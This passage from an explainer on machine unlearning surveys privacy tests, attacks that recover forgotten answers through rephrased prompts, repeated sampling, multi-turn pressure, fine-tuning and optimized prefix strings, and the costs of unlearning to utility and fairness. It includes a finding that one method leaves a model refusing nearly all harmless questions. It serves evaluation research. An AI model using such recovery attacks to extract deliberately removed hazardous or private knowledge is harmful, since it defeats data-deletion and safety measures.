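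For each picture, Hayes and colleagues took 128 models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never seen it. They converted each model's probability p for the correct label to a score, s = log(p / (1 − p)), and fitted a bell curve to each group of scores. The chance that a target model with score s once trained on the picture is then

N(s; μ_f, σ_f) / [N(s; μ_f, σ_f) + N(s; μ_u, σ_u)]

Here N is the height at s of the bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The subscript f marks the models that forgot the picture and u the models that never saw it. For picture A the means are 3 and 1, respectively. If both standard deviations are 1, a target model with a score of 3 has an 88% chance of having trained on the picture.

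Before unlearning, both the single-rule test and U-LiRA were right more than 78% of the time. After the two best unlearning methods, the single-rule test fell below 55%, close to guessing, but U-LiRA's lead over guessing was two to three times as large. The two tests ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order, so the single-rule test, which takes less compute, may be good enough for choosing a method, but not for telling a particular person that her record is safe.

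The averages also concealed cases where unlearning reduced privacy. With every method, some of the forgotten pictures became easier to identify as training data than before. Many retained pictures did too. One method, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, left nearly 70% of the retained pictures more exposed. One person's deletion request can therefore reduce the privacy of people whose data is retained. Hayes and colleagues suspect overfitting, since many methods train further on the retained data to repair the model.

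Test results also depend partly on chance. Hayes and colleagues made 100 models unlearn the same picture; the models differed only in the order of their training data. U-LiRA identified the picture as former training data in 90 of them and missed it in the other ten.

They also tried U-LiRA on PaLM 2, a Google language model, which they fine-tuned on 1,000 ordinary examples plus 100 random strings, 100 invented private details and 100 false answers. U-LiRA's accuracy stayed at 80% or more for the private details and the false answers, however long the unlearning ran. After two passes over the data, U-LiRA could barely identify the random strings, but further unlearning made them easy to identify again, because the model then found them far less probable than a model that had never seen them would.

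This suggests stopping unlearning separately for each record, once the model assigns it no higher probability than an untrained model would. Hayes and colleagues tried this with the random strings, and U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time. The strings kept becoming less probable after unlearning had stopped for them, probably because the model was learning to assign low probability to every random string.

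U-LiRA assumes a strong attacker who knows the training procedure and has plenty of similar data. It also requires many models. The PaLM 2 test was feasible only because the private details were added during a short fine-tuning stage, and nobody could repeat it for a record in the pretraining data of a large chatbot. An ordinary outsider would have much less success, but a company that promises erasure usually can't know who will attack its model later or what resources they will have.

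*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (USENIX Security, 2025) introduces RULI, an attack that measures both how well a tester can tell unlearned models from retrained ones and how much the unlearned models reveal about individual records. On image collections and Wikipedia text, it found leaks that earlier tests had missed, and sensitive records were particularly exposed. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) adds a third possible verdict, that the record is still in the retained data. Like the older tests, however, its attack uses one rule for the whole population, so it can miss the people most at risk.

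### Asking for the forgotten answers

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues compared how closely unlearned models resemble a retrained model with how well they resist determined questioning in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (August 2026). They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all of TOFU, then applied six of the methods described earlier, each starting from that model. NPO, SimNPO, AltPO and RMU change the weights, while SPUL and ICUL only add to the prompt.

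The two prompt methods scored poorly on forget quality, especially when there were more authors to forget, so Gupta and colleagues attacked only the other four. They used the smallest forget set, which has 40 questions about two authors. Another language model rewrote each question in eight styles, such as role play and multiple choice, and tried again when an attempt failed. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how much of the true answer it contained, and any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

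| Method | Forget quality, 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors | Answers recovered, 2 authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | – | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.965 | 0.942 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.924 | 0.984 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.466 | 0.581 | 84.3% |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.006 | 0.001 | not attacked |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.088 | 0.006 | not attacked |

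SimNPO has a nearly perfect forget quality on two authors, yet the attacks that worked 87.5% of the time on the original model still worked 74.7% of the time. Even the style closest to simply asking the question succeeded 77.5% to 82.5% of the time, depending on the unlearning method. Multiple choice was the least successful style, at 45% to 50% against NPO, SimNPO and AltPO, and 70% against RMU.

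Forget quality and a membership measure also gave different results in the same study. With two authors to forget, SimNPO scored 4.28 on the membership measure and NPO scored 29.43, where 0 is best, though both had a forget quality above 0.9.

The recovery rates depend on the judge's scores, which are sometimes wrong. One of the researchers checked ten answers without knowing their scores and agreed with the judge on seven. Two of the other three were wrong answers that the judge had counted as recoveries, including one that scored 0.739 despite naming the wrong occupations for both of an author's parents. In the third, the model had revealed the true answer but scored 0.190, just under the threshold. Ten hand-picked answers are too few to estimate an error rate.

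Across all 1,280 answers, the judge's scores correlated strongly (0.924) with a measure of word overlap with the true answers. This is weaker support than it seems, because a wrong answer in the right form also shares most of its words with the true one.

A bigger problem is that Gupta and colleagues give no recovery rate for a model that was never trained on data about the authors. Such a model would sometimes guess right. In their main example, a model unlearned with SimNPO correctly gives Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which anyone could guess from his name. The judge also accepts some wrong answers, so even a model without the data might have a substantial recovery rate. We therefore can't tell how much of NPO's 72.8% recovery rate comes from memory and how much from guessing. The comparison with the original model still holds, and it suggests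 that unlearning changed the models' answers much less than forget quality implied.

Translating the questions recovered far less. Gupta and colleagues asked the four models the questions in seven other languages, without the pressure, and counted 33 leaks in 1,116 answers, or 2.95%. The rate was 10% in German, 5% in Spanish, and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. But they counted an answer as a leak if its word overlap with the true answer exceeded 0.3, so these rates aren't comparable with those from the other tests. They also don't report a rate on the translated questions for the model before unlearning, which might also have done poorly in Hindi on authors it was trained on only in English.

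### Many answers to the same question

Benchmarks usually have the model choose the most probable token at every step, so it always gives the same answer to a given question, but chatbots usually pick tokens partly at random. If 2% of a model's answers reveal a phone number it was supposed to forget, a test with one answer will probably miss the leak. Over 100 answers, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

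Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, turned this into a measure:

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)]

Each S is the leakage score of one answer, between 0 and 1, so leak@k is the expected score of the most revealing answer out of k. If the scores are only 0 or 1, it is the chance that at least one of the k answers leaks. Reisizadeh and colleagues generated 200 answers per question and calculated leak@k from those. On TOFU they used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with 20 authors to forget, and another language model checked whether each answer implied the true one. These are the results at the most random setting they tried:

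| Model | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| Retrained model | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.653 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO, a later variant | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues' conclusion that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting looks too strong given the retrained model's results. That model never saw the 20 authors, yet with 128 tries per question, it gave at least one answer that counted as a leak for 62% of the questions. It was guessing, and some TOFU questions, such as those about an author's gender, have few plausible answers. The useful figure is therefore the difference between a method's leak rate and the retrained model's. After 128 answers, NPO's rate is 12 points higher, which suggests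 that some knowledge remains, and BLUR-NPO's is 7 points lower.

RULE, a method proposed by Reisizadeh and colleagues, repeatedly samples answers from the model during unlearning and adds to the forget set any that leak the targeted information. The resulting model almost never answers questions about that information correctly, even by luck. This may be what a developer wants for dangerous knowledge, but it differs greatly from how a retrained model behaves, so someone looking for traces of the deletion might find them in the answers the model consistently avoids.

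A model can also have a low leak@k because it is broken. On the biology questions in WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, the NPO model's score stayed at 26% however many answers the researchers sampled, while the RMU model's score rose. When the researchers added "I don't know" as an option, the NPO model chose it more than 90% of the time, and when they asked it to write freely, it produced gibberish.

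Repeated sampling helps an attacker more when the answers are easy to check. If two answers in a hundred contain the right phone number, the attacker still has to find out which two. This is easy with a password, which the attacker can try, and much harder with a step in a laboratory procedure, where each wrong attempt takes weeks.

### Second thoughts and further training

Ordinary conversation can undo some forgetting. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, used WMDP's four-option questions to test models that had unlearned hazardous biology. After NPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct got 24.9% right, about what guessing would give. When they asked it to reconsider, without telling it whether it had been wrong, it got 47.8%. The original model's score hardly changed, from 66.9% to 65.5%, so reconsidering doesn't improve answers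 in general. But Zephyr-7B after NPO stayed near 25% even when asked to reconsider.

RMU held up on both models, at least when nobody told them they were wrong. This seems to be partly because RMU makes models unresponsive. When Pan and Wang told the original Llama model that an answer was wrong, it changed the answer 99.8% of the time. After RMU, it did so only 17.6% of the time.

Further training is a more severe test, and it can use harmless text. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, cite an earlier experiment in which RMU reduced Zephyr-7B's score on hazardous biology from 64.4% to 29.9%. Training on five samples from the retain set brought it back to 62.4%. O'Brien and colleagues saw a similar recovery after training on Wikipedia text (see the previous section), but only in models that had once known the material.

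In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that when training on harmless text restores forgotten knowledge, the form of the text matters more than whether it is about the forgotten subject, contrary to what researchers had assumed. They had Llama-2-7B-chat unlearn ten TOFU authors, then trained some copies of the unlearned model on other facts about the same authors, such as their birthplaces, and other copies on questions asking for the full names of different authors. The forgotten authors' full names reappeared more strongly in the answers of the copies trained on the name questions. After 50 steps of unlearning with gradient ascent, the related facts restored none of the names, while the name questions restored them within a few steps.

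An earlier benchmark had found the opposite, that how much knowledge comes back depends on how closely the retraining text matches the forgotten subject. Yoon and colleagues attributed this partly to the benchmark's larger training sets receiving more training steps. When they gave every set the same number of steps and used the best result reached during training, most of the difference disappeared. Meaningless filler text restored answers about Harry Potter about as well as descriptions of the characters did.

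Yoon and colleagues' explanation is that unlearning mostly damages the wording around a fact. Nearly all of TOFU's answers about names begin with something like "The full name of the author is". The researchers found that unlearning lowered the probability of these repeated words much more than that of the names themselves. If the model can't begin the sentence, it never gets to the name. Training on other people's names restores the opening words, and the model can then produce the old name.

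If that is right, rewording the forget set before unlearning should help, because suppressing one phrase would no longer be enough. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rephrase the questions in many forms. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the reworded set, the name questions no longer elicited the names. The model also kept more of what it was meant to retain, averaging 0.31 on the retained authors instead of 0.16.

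These results are more convincing than the recovery rates from prompting because an answer counted only if it contained the complete name, and a model that never learned a name like Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti is very unlikely to produce it by chance. They also matter to anyone who offers fine-tuning as a service. A provider could reject training data that mentions a person it has promised to forget, but it can't realistically reject every file containing questions that ask for somebody's name.

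### When the test is at fault

Some tests of unlearning can supply the answer they are meant to detect. A *soft token* attack adds a few adjustable vectors to the model's input and tunes them until the model produces a chosen text. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) used this attack to produce TOFU answers from several versions of Llama-2-7B-chat. The attack needed an average of 2.95 vectors for the version trained on TOFU, between 3.06 and 3.40 for the unlearned versions, and 3.07 for the original model, which had never seen TOFU's invented authors. A single vector could also make a model output 150 random characters, which no training set would have contained. Earlier studies had used such attacks as evidence that unlearning fails, but the attacks show only that someone who already knows the answer can get a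 model to repeat it.

Feng and colleagues raise a similar doubt about attacks that place an optimized string of ordinary tokens before each question. One published attack on the WMDP biology questions used a string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000, which could carry about 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits. With this string, the model answered 55% of about 1,300 four-option questions correctly. At 2 bits per answer, encoding those correct answers takes 1,300 × 0.55 × 2 = 1,430 bits, so in principle the string could have contained them all.

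The string had room for the answers, but that doesn't prove it contained them. Feng and colleagues therefore optimized a string on a model they had overtrained on the test questions, then placed it before the questions they gave to an ordinary model. The ordinary model's score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as evidence that a string can inject knowledge. But the string might have helped the model use biology it already knew, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

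Training tests have the same weakness. Feng and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions about the fictional authors in TOFU and trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU, on some of them. The model improved on questions about authors it had not been trained on. The authors are unrelated to one another, but the wrong options seem to contain patterns that a model can learn. A tester who saw the same improvement in an unlearned model could easily mistake it for recovered knowledge.

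The answer format can also change the conclusion. With the optimized string in place, an unlearned model got 53.9% of the WMDP biology questions right when Feng and colleagues took its most probable letter as the answer, but 26.3% when they had it write the answer out. The first result suggests that most of the knowledge is still there, and the second suggests that it is gone. The written answers matter more if the concern is a chatbot explaining things to people.

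Other flaws in the tests make unlearning look more effective than it is, so none of this means that it works better than people thought. In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) made small, harmless changes to popular benchmarks. In one, they asked about a forgotten TOFU author and a retained one in the same message. A retrained model makes something up about the forgotten author and answers correctly about the retained one. A model trained to refuse questions about the forgotten authors refused to answer either question. ECO, a method that first classifies questions as forgotten or retained, often did the same, but in one case it classified the pair as retained and answered both.

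In WMDP's tests of harmless knowledge, Thaker and colleagues replaced one wrong option in each question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the texts to be forgotten. The original Zephyr-7B generally scored slightly higher with this change. After RMU, its overall score on general knowledge fell by 28 percentage points, although the same model had looked almost undamaged on the original questions.

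They also passed TOFU with a filter that looks for the forgotten authors' names and replaces the answer with an apology. It blocked all the questions about 2 or 10 authors and 99.7% of those about 20, without affecting any others, and it left the model unchanged. ECO's success on WMDP also depended on a quirk of the test. Its sorter had learned to look for the word "college" in a heading that the test software adds to the harmless questions. Without the heading, the sorter was right 37% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

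These weaknesses affect a large part of the field. Thaker and colleagues looked at 72 papers from 2024 on unlearning in language models and found that 31% used TOFU or WMDP.

Benchmarks that test facts one at a time can also miss facts that a model could infer from others it retains. A model might lose the name of a woman's employer but retain the address of her office and the name of the company that occupies the building. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) map such related facts and the model's confidence in each, then have a language model judge whether the forgotten fact can be inferred from them. By this measure, unlearning was less effective than standard tests had indicated.

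Feng and colleagues recommend that testers state how much information an attack itself could supply, and report results in several answer formats. They also suggest checking whether a very short prompt can make the model reproduce a long passage it was supposed to forget. If it can, the passage must still be in the model, though failing to find such a prompt proves little.

A simpler safeguard is to run every attack on a model that never had the knowledge. Reisizadeh and colleagues report this comparison, and it changes what their other figures mean. The study by Gupta and colleagues lacks it, so its results are hard to interpret. TOFU and MUSE make the comparison easy because researchers add the material to be forgotten themselves. For hazardous biology, the closest substitute is a model pretrained on filtered data, like those of O'Brien and colleagues. When a real person asks a chatbot's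 maker to make it forget her, there is usually no such model to compare against.

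## What forgetting costs the rest of a model

An unlearned model is usually somewhat worse than the original at things it was supposed to keep. Perfect forgetting would cause part of this loss too, because a model that learns from less data usually predicts less well. The loss of utility therefore has two parts:

original − unlearned = (original − retrained) + (retrained − unlearned)

The first bracket is the damage from having less data, which is unavoidable for any method that behaves like the retrained model. The second bracket is the damage the method itself does.

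### Less data or a bad method

Suppose a classifier of skin photographs has an accuracy of 90%. A clinic withdraws its pictures, which include most of the examples of a rare rash, and a model retrained without them has an accuracy of 86%. The developer tries three unlearning methods:

| Method | Accuracy | Total loss | From having less data | From the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86% | 4 | 4 | 0 |
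| B | 89% | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| C | 83% | 7 | 4 | 3 |

A loses 4 points of accuracy, four times as much as B, but retraining without the clinic's pictures would lose the same amount, so the 4 points shouldn't count against A. Equal accuracy doesn't prove that A removed all the pictures' influence, since two models can be right equally often about different photographs. B's model is 3 points more accurate than one trained without the pictures, most likely because it still makes use of them. A developer who compared only the total loss of accuracy would miss this and choose B.

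Oesterling, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Machine Unlearning*, measured all three accuracies for small models that predict whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. In one test they deleted 20% of the training records, all from the largest racial group. Accuracy fell from 66.6% to 65.3% with both their unlearning method and retraining, so the whole loss came from having less data. They also tried an older method, PRU, on a model trained without their fairness penalty. Retraining lowered that model's accuracy from 65.4% to 65.2%, while PRU raised it to 68.8%. PRU therefore imitated retraining poorly, though users might welcome the extra accuracy.

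With image classifiers, too, an unlearning method can appear harmless because it has hardly changed the model. *Challenging Forgets* (2024) tests ways to make a ResNet-50, a standard image network, forget a random set of pictures. It compares retraining the network with four methods that need less compute.

| Method | Accuracy on new pictures | Accuracy on forgotten pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 94.2% | 94.4% |
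| More training on the retain set | 91.5% | 95.5% |
| The same, with a penalty that pushes weights to zero | 92.5% | 97.6% |
| Retraining only the last layers | 87.3% | 95.5% |
| More training of only the last layers | 94.2% | 99.99% |

The last method did no measurable damage, but the model still recognized practically every picture it was supposed to forget. The retrained model treated those pictures like any others it had never seen. Retraining only the last layers came closer to this result on the forgotten pictures, but lowered the model's score on new ones by almost 7 points.

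### When there is no retrained model

In tests on TOFU's invented authors, SimNPO lowered the match with correct answers about the retained authors from 0.98 to 0.54. A model retrained without the forgotten authors scored 0.97, so the missing data accounts for 0.01 of the 0.44 drop and the method for the other 0.43.

For a capability such as hazardous biology, there is usually no retrained model to compare against, and people could disagree about what text its training should leave out. The two filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed different amounts of text, and the filtered models scored 1.7 and 0.1 points lower than the unfiltered one on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The unavoidable loss therefore depends on which text the developer counts as part of the subject. When RMU, which distorts a model's activations on hazardous text, lowers MMLU by a point or two and virology by much more,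 nobody can say how much of this loss an ideal removal would also have caused. Some of the virology loss may be intended.

Sometimes the size of the forget set settles the matter anyway. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The gains do not make up for the losses*, used unlearning to make three chat models with about 7 billion parameters safer. Their forget set had 1,400 harmful examples, whereas Llama-2 had trained on 2 trillion tokens. Leaving out so few examples would hardly have changed the model, so practically all the damage must come from the methods. These are the results for Llama-2-7B-chat:

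| Method | Refuses harmful prompts from the forget set | Refuses harmless prompts | Average of knowledge and reasoning tests | Conversation rating (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 8.0% | 51.3 | 4.96 |
| Gradient ascent | 95.5% | 98.7% | 47.9 | 2.65 |
| NPO | 94.9% | 54.8% | 50.2 | 4.07 |
| RMU | 67.2% | 8.0% | 51.2 | 5.06 |

The harmless prompts were 250 questions that sound dangerous but aren't, such as how to kill a computer process. After gradient ascent, the model refused nearly all of them. Jailbreaks succeeded only 1.25% of the time instead of 53%, but that is much less impressive when the model also refuses harmless questions. RMU did no damage on these prompts, but it didn't make the model safer either.

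The problem barely showed in scores on the knowledge and reasoning tests. Most of these tests are multiple-choice, so a model can do well without writing a useful reply. Zhao and colleagues also compared the models' internal activations and found that gradient ascent had moved the activations for harmless questions toward those for prompts the original model refused. The model probably still had the knowledge it needed to answer the harmless questions.

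### Paris and Rome

Unlearning damages related knowledge because a model uses many of the same weights for related facts. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, an online account of hundreds of small experiments, describes training a model to stop completing "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The model also unlearned that the capital of Italy is Rome, about 75% as strongly.

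A model can become less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" by losing the fact itself, the meaning of "capital", or the tendency to put a noun after "is". Ordinary unlearning doesn't distinguish among these changes, because all of them lower the probability of the forbidden answer.

The size of the side effect depends on how far the two facts pull the weights in the same direction. Let g_F and g_I be the gradients of the model's error on the French and the Italian fact. A small step of gradient ascent on the French fact moves the weights by η · g_F. The error on the French fact then rises by about η · (g_F · g_F), and the error on the Italian one by about η · (g_F · g_I). The relative side effect is

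(g_F · g_I) / (g_F · g_F)

If the two facts depended on separate weights, this value would be 0. At 0.75, most of the push against Paris also pushes against Rome.

The side effect tended to be somewhat stronger for countries closer to France, with exceptions. It was very weak in languages with other alphabets, and the false statement that Paris is the capital of Italy did not become less likely. The researchers guess that the model mostly lost its understanding of the English word "capital" in that context. This fits the finding by Yoon and colleagues in the previous section that unlearning mainly damages the wording around a fact. The 75% comes from one small demonstration and may not hold for other facts or models. But if hazardous biology behaves similarly, a model could lose many harmless concepts along with the dangerous ones, and training on harmless biology could bring both back.

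### Changing only some of the weights

Most methods try to repair such damage by training on the retain set. The researchers behind the Paris experiment argue that it is better not to cause it, because a trained model's weights are the product of a very expensive search and are hard to restore. Their remedy, *Disruption Masking*, compares two gradients for every weight. One, u, is the gradient of the forget loss, which falls as the model forgets. The other, r, is the gradient of the error on some retain examples. The weight changes only if both have the same sign:

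change in weight j = −η · u_j if u_j · r_j > 0, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a model has three weights, with u = (0.8, −0.5, 0.3) and r = (0.2, 0.4, 0.1). An ordinary step changes the retain error by about −η(u · r). Here u · r = 0.16 − 0.20 + 0.03 = −0.01, so the retain error rises slightly. The mask blocks the second weight, which raises the sum to 0.19, so the retain error falls. Forgetting slows by about a quarter, because the blocked weight accounts for 0.25 of the 0.98 total in u · u.

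An older technique adjusts the whole update so that its combined effect on the retain examples is zero. Some weights can still move in a harmful direction as long as others offset them. In tests, this helped, but less than masking each weight separately.

MUDMAN combines the mask with meta-learning, in which a copy of the model relearns the forbidden material during unlearning so that hidden knowledge resurfaces and the method can keep removing it. In its developers' tests of resistance to further training, MUDMAN outperformed TAR, an earlier method that also used meta-learning, by 40%.

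A commenter objected that one plot showed a large rise in error on retained text, which would make the model much less useful. A researcher replied that the plot compared two techniques at the same fast training speed, and that slower unlearning would reduce the damage, though not entirely. The commenter also found the drop in WMDP scores weak, and the researcher agreed. A newer version, which removes irrelevant parts of the activations before calculating the gradients, lowered the score from 40% to 28% without any training on the retain set and with very little damage to performance on ordinary web text. The idea resembles CIR, which left MMLU almost unchanged in the relearning experiments described earlier.

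A mask can protect only what the retain examples represent. If none of them involves capital cities, the mask won't stop the model from forgetting that Rome is the capital of Italy. A developer removing hazardous biology would therefore want harmless biology in the retain set, but the researchers who introduced RMU found that including such text interfered with forgetting. A similar conflict arises with a mask wherever removing dangerous knowledge and keeping harmless knowledge require changing the same weights in opposite directions.

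### When change is not damage

Accuracy at release also doesn't measure a model's *plasticity*, its ability to learn new tasks. Many customers train a model further on their own data, and a defence against relearning can make that harder. In the extreme case, a model that barely responds to any training would resist relearning, but customers could hardly adapt it to their own tasks.

Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*, traced part of this problem to how defences measure damage. These defences typically simulate an attack by training the model on forgotten answers, then adjust the weights to keep those answers suppressed. They may also penalize differences from a reference model on the retain set. If the reference is the model before the simulated training, every change counts as damage, including useful learning.

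Suppose the unlearned model gives the right answer to a retained question with probability 0.60. Further training raises this to 0.70 without the defence and 0.69 with it, so the defence's actual effect is a reduction of 0.01. The penalty, however, is based on the defended model's 0.09 change from before the further training, and it pushes the probability back toward 0.60.

Their method, update-matched unlearning (UMU), uses the second comparison. It starts from a model that another method has already unlearned, and repeats the first three steps many times:

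1. Train a copy of the defended model on forgotten answers and record how its weights change.
2. Add the same changes to the defended model and to a frozen copy of the undefended one.
3. Adjust the defence so that the forgotten answers stay suppressed and the two models agree on the retain set.
4. At the end, briefly train several saved versions on a new task, and use the results to choose which one to release.

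The researchers tested UMU on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct after it had unlearned two TOFU authors with gradient difference. The second column below shows how much of the correct answers appeared in the model's replies about retained authors. The third shows how much of the forgotten answers appeared after an attacker retrained the model on 10% of the forget set and tested it on the rest. The three unlearned models scored between 18 and 20 on this measure before the attack. The last column shows the model's accuracy at sorting news articles after training on that task.

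| Model | Retained authors | Forgotten answers after attack | News sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 93.5 | – | 86.7% |
| Gradient difference | 89.4 | 45.4 | 82.0% |
| With defence, compared with the old model | 93.1 | 23.9 | 78.9% |
| With UMU | 92.9 | 25.0 | 85.2% |

The attack raised the score for forgotten answers by about 26 points after gradient difference alone, but by only 5 to 7 points with either defence. Both defences also recovered most of the performance lost on retained authors, but they differed in how well the model could learn afterwards. When Li and colleagues tripled the weight of the penalty, the version that used the old model as its reference did even better under attack, scoring 9.7, but reached only 74.4% on news. UMU scored 11.3 under attack and 84.6% on news. A developer who tested only for relearning would have chosen the version that was worse at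 learning new material.

The gain on news sorting partly reflects selection, because the researchers used short news-sorting trials to choose the released version. On three tasks not used in that choice, UMU improved on gradient difference by about 1 point each, compared with 3 points on news. The protection also depends on the unlearning method UMU is used with. After RMU, the same attack raised the score for forgotten answers to 88.0, and UMU lowered this only to 52.3. With NPO, which already resisted the attack, UMU changed the score by 3 points. The main results don't include a model retrained without the forgotten data, although TOFU would allow one, so they don't show how much of the remaining score comes from guessing.

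### When one group deletes more than others

After unlearning, a model's average accuracy can stay the same while its predictions get worse for one group of people. This may happen because some groups request deletion more often than others. *Group-robust Machine Unlearning* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found wealthier and better-educated people more likely to make these requests.

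One study deleted pictures of men labelled "attractive" from the training data of a classifier that judges whether faces in celebrity photographs are attractive. Accuracy on that group fell as more of these pictures were deleted, even with full retraining. In one comparison, the retrained model's accuracy on the group differed from the original model's by about 10 points. This loss comes from having less data, so an unlearning method that perfectly matched retraining would reproduce it.

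De Min and colleagues propose retraining the model with the affected group's remaining pictures drawn more often. They weight each picture by its group's original size divided by the number of pictures left. If 500 of a group's 1,000 pictures remain, each is drawn twice as often as a picture from an unaffected group. The affected group's accuracy ended up within about half a point of the original. They also built MIU, an approximate method that uses the same weights without retraining from scratch, and report that it outperformed three existing methods on three image collections.

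Drawing a group's remaining pictures more often doesn't add variety. If only five of 1,000 remain, the model trains on the same five faces over and over. The developer also needs to know everyone's group, which may mean storing sensitive data such as ethnicity. And because how often each group is drawn depends on how many people left it, the deleted records still slightly influence the new model. Few people would object to a company keeping a record that 500 men left, but strictly speaking, the result isn't the retrained model that exact unlearning requires.

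Oesterling and colleagues started from models that developers had already trained to be fair. They used logistic regression on records of criminal defendants, incomes and high-school students, with race as the group. Their main measure was the *equalized odds difference*, which compares error rates between two groups:

½ · (|difference in false positive rates| + |difference in true positive rates|)

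Suppose the model wrongly flags 30% of one group's non-reoffenders and 20% of the other's, and correctly flags 70% and 64% of their reoffenders, respectively. The average difference between the groups is ½ · (0.10 + 0.06) = 0.08.

One way to reduce it is to add a penalty during training when people with the same outcome get different average scores in the two groups. But the usual Newton step doesn't work with this penalty, because it corrects the weights using only the deleted record's gradient. The penalty compares each person with everyone in the other group who had the same outcome, so removing one record changes many comparisons. Oesterling and colleagues recalculate the penalty without the deleted person and include the difference in the step. They prove that their method meets a certificate of the kind described earlier, and they limit how much less fair the resulting model can be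 than a model retrained with the penalty.

The tests deleted records at random, only from the majority group, or only from the minority group. In most of them, the fair unlearning method stayed close to fair retraining and ran 2 to 20 times faster. On the defendants' records, it was clearly fairer than methods that ignored fairness. However, the fair methods sometimes had a larger gap in overall accuracy between groups, because the penalty targets particular kinds of error. The proofs require a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, so they don't apply to neural networks.

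Overall accuracy can hold steady even when deletion removes almost all of a minority group's records. In the income data, the minority made up about 10% of the records, and deleting 10% of the dataset from that group left the accuracy of an ordinary retrained model at about 82%. The methods without a fairness penalty even became fairer by the equalized odds measure, while the results of fair retraining varied widely because too few minority records remained to compare. Oesterling and colleagues warn of a vicious circle in which worse predictions for a group lead more of its members to withdraw their data.

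### Small classes in a sharded model

SISA, which trains separate models on parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote, creates a different problem for small groups. If a class has 40 examples and the data is split at random into 20 parts, each model is trained on two examples of that class on average. The chance that a given model gets none is 0.95^40, or about 13%, so two or three of the 20 models will probably have no examples of the class.

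Voting can make this worse. Suppose each model recognizes a common class 90% of the time and a rare one 40% of the time, the models err independently, and a correct answer needs at least 11 of the 20 votes. The group will almost always recognize the common class, but it will recognize the rare one only about 13% of the time. A single model trained on all 40 examples might do much better. Slicing doesn't help, because it only changes the order in which each model sees its share.

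Oesterling and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Koch and Soll, whose title states that SISA "comes at the expense of minority classes". Babeș-Bolyai University's *Intelligent techniques Lecture12* describes the same weakness in medical imaging, where a rare class may be the disease that doctors most need to find.

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion about SISA in *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair*. They trained small neural networks on data about incomes, bank customers and criminal defendants, and compared SISA with retraining and with a method that subtracts recorded training updates. Deleting 1% to 20% of the records at random had no clear effect on fairness with any method. They then deleted half the records of one group, either the advantaged or the disadvantaged. For this test they used a version of SISA that puts the records most likely to be deleted into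 the same shards, and it scored best on one measure of fairness in nine of ten comparisons.

That measure, *disparate impact*, is the ratio between two groups' rates of favourable predictions, and a ratio of 1 counts as perfectly fair. If the model predicts a high income for 12% of women and 30% of men, the ratio is 0.4. A model that predicted a high income for everyone would score 1, so a good ratio may come from less accurate predictions. Even before any deletions, SISA was up to 10% less accurate than an ordinary model on the two larger datasets. The special version also requires the company to know in advance which group will ask for their data to be deleted.

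The two sets of findings don't necessarily conflict. Koch and Soll studied rare labels, which a model may stop recognizing when it sees too few examples. Zhang and colleagues compared men with women, or people of different races or ages, in tasks with two possible labels. A hospital could find that a model trained with SISA performs equally well for men and women but misses most cases of a rare disease in both.

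### Rare records are easier to detect

People with unusual data may also get less privacy from unlearning. Wei, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, using emails from the energy company Enron. The Houston area code 713 appears in them 135,307 times, while 484, for Allentown, appears once. A tester who picks emails at random will almost never include one with a rare code.

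They trained GPT-2 on 10,000 emails and made it forget 100 in each of three tests. The first used 100 random emails. The second used the same emails, but with each phone number's area code changed to the rarest one before training. The third used real emails that contained rare area codes. The second test isolates the effect of rarity because its emails differ from those in the first only in their area codes.

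The researchers measured leakage by comparing the unlearned model with a retrained one. For each model, they calculated how often a membership test ranks a forgotten email as more likely to be training data than an unseen email. If this happens 60% of the time for the unlearned model and 50% for the retrained one, the leakage is (0.60 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.20. A value of 0 means the test gives the same result for both models.

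| Method | Random emails | Same emails, rarest code | Emails with rare codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.190 | 0.283 | 0.340 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.089 | 0.140 | 0.127 |
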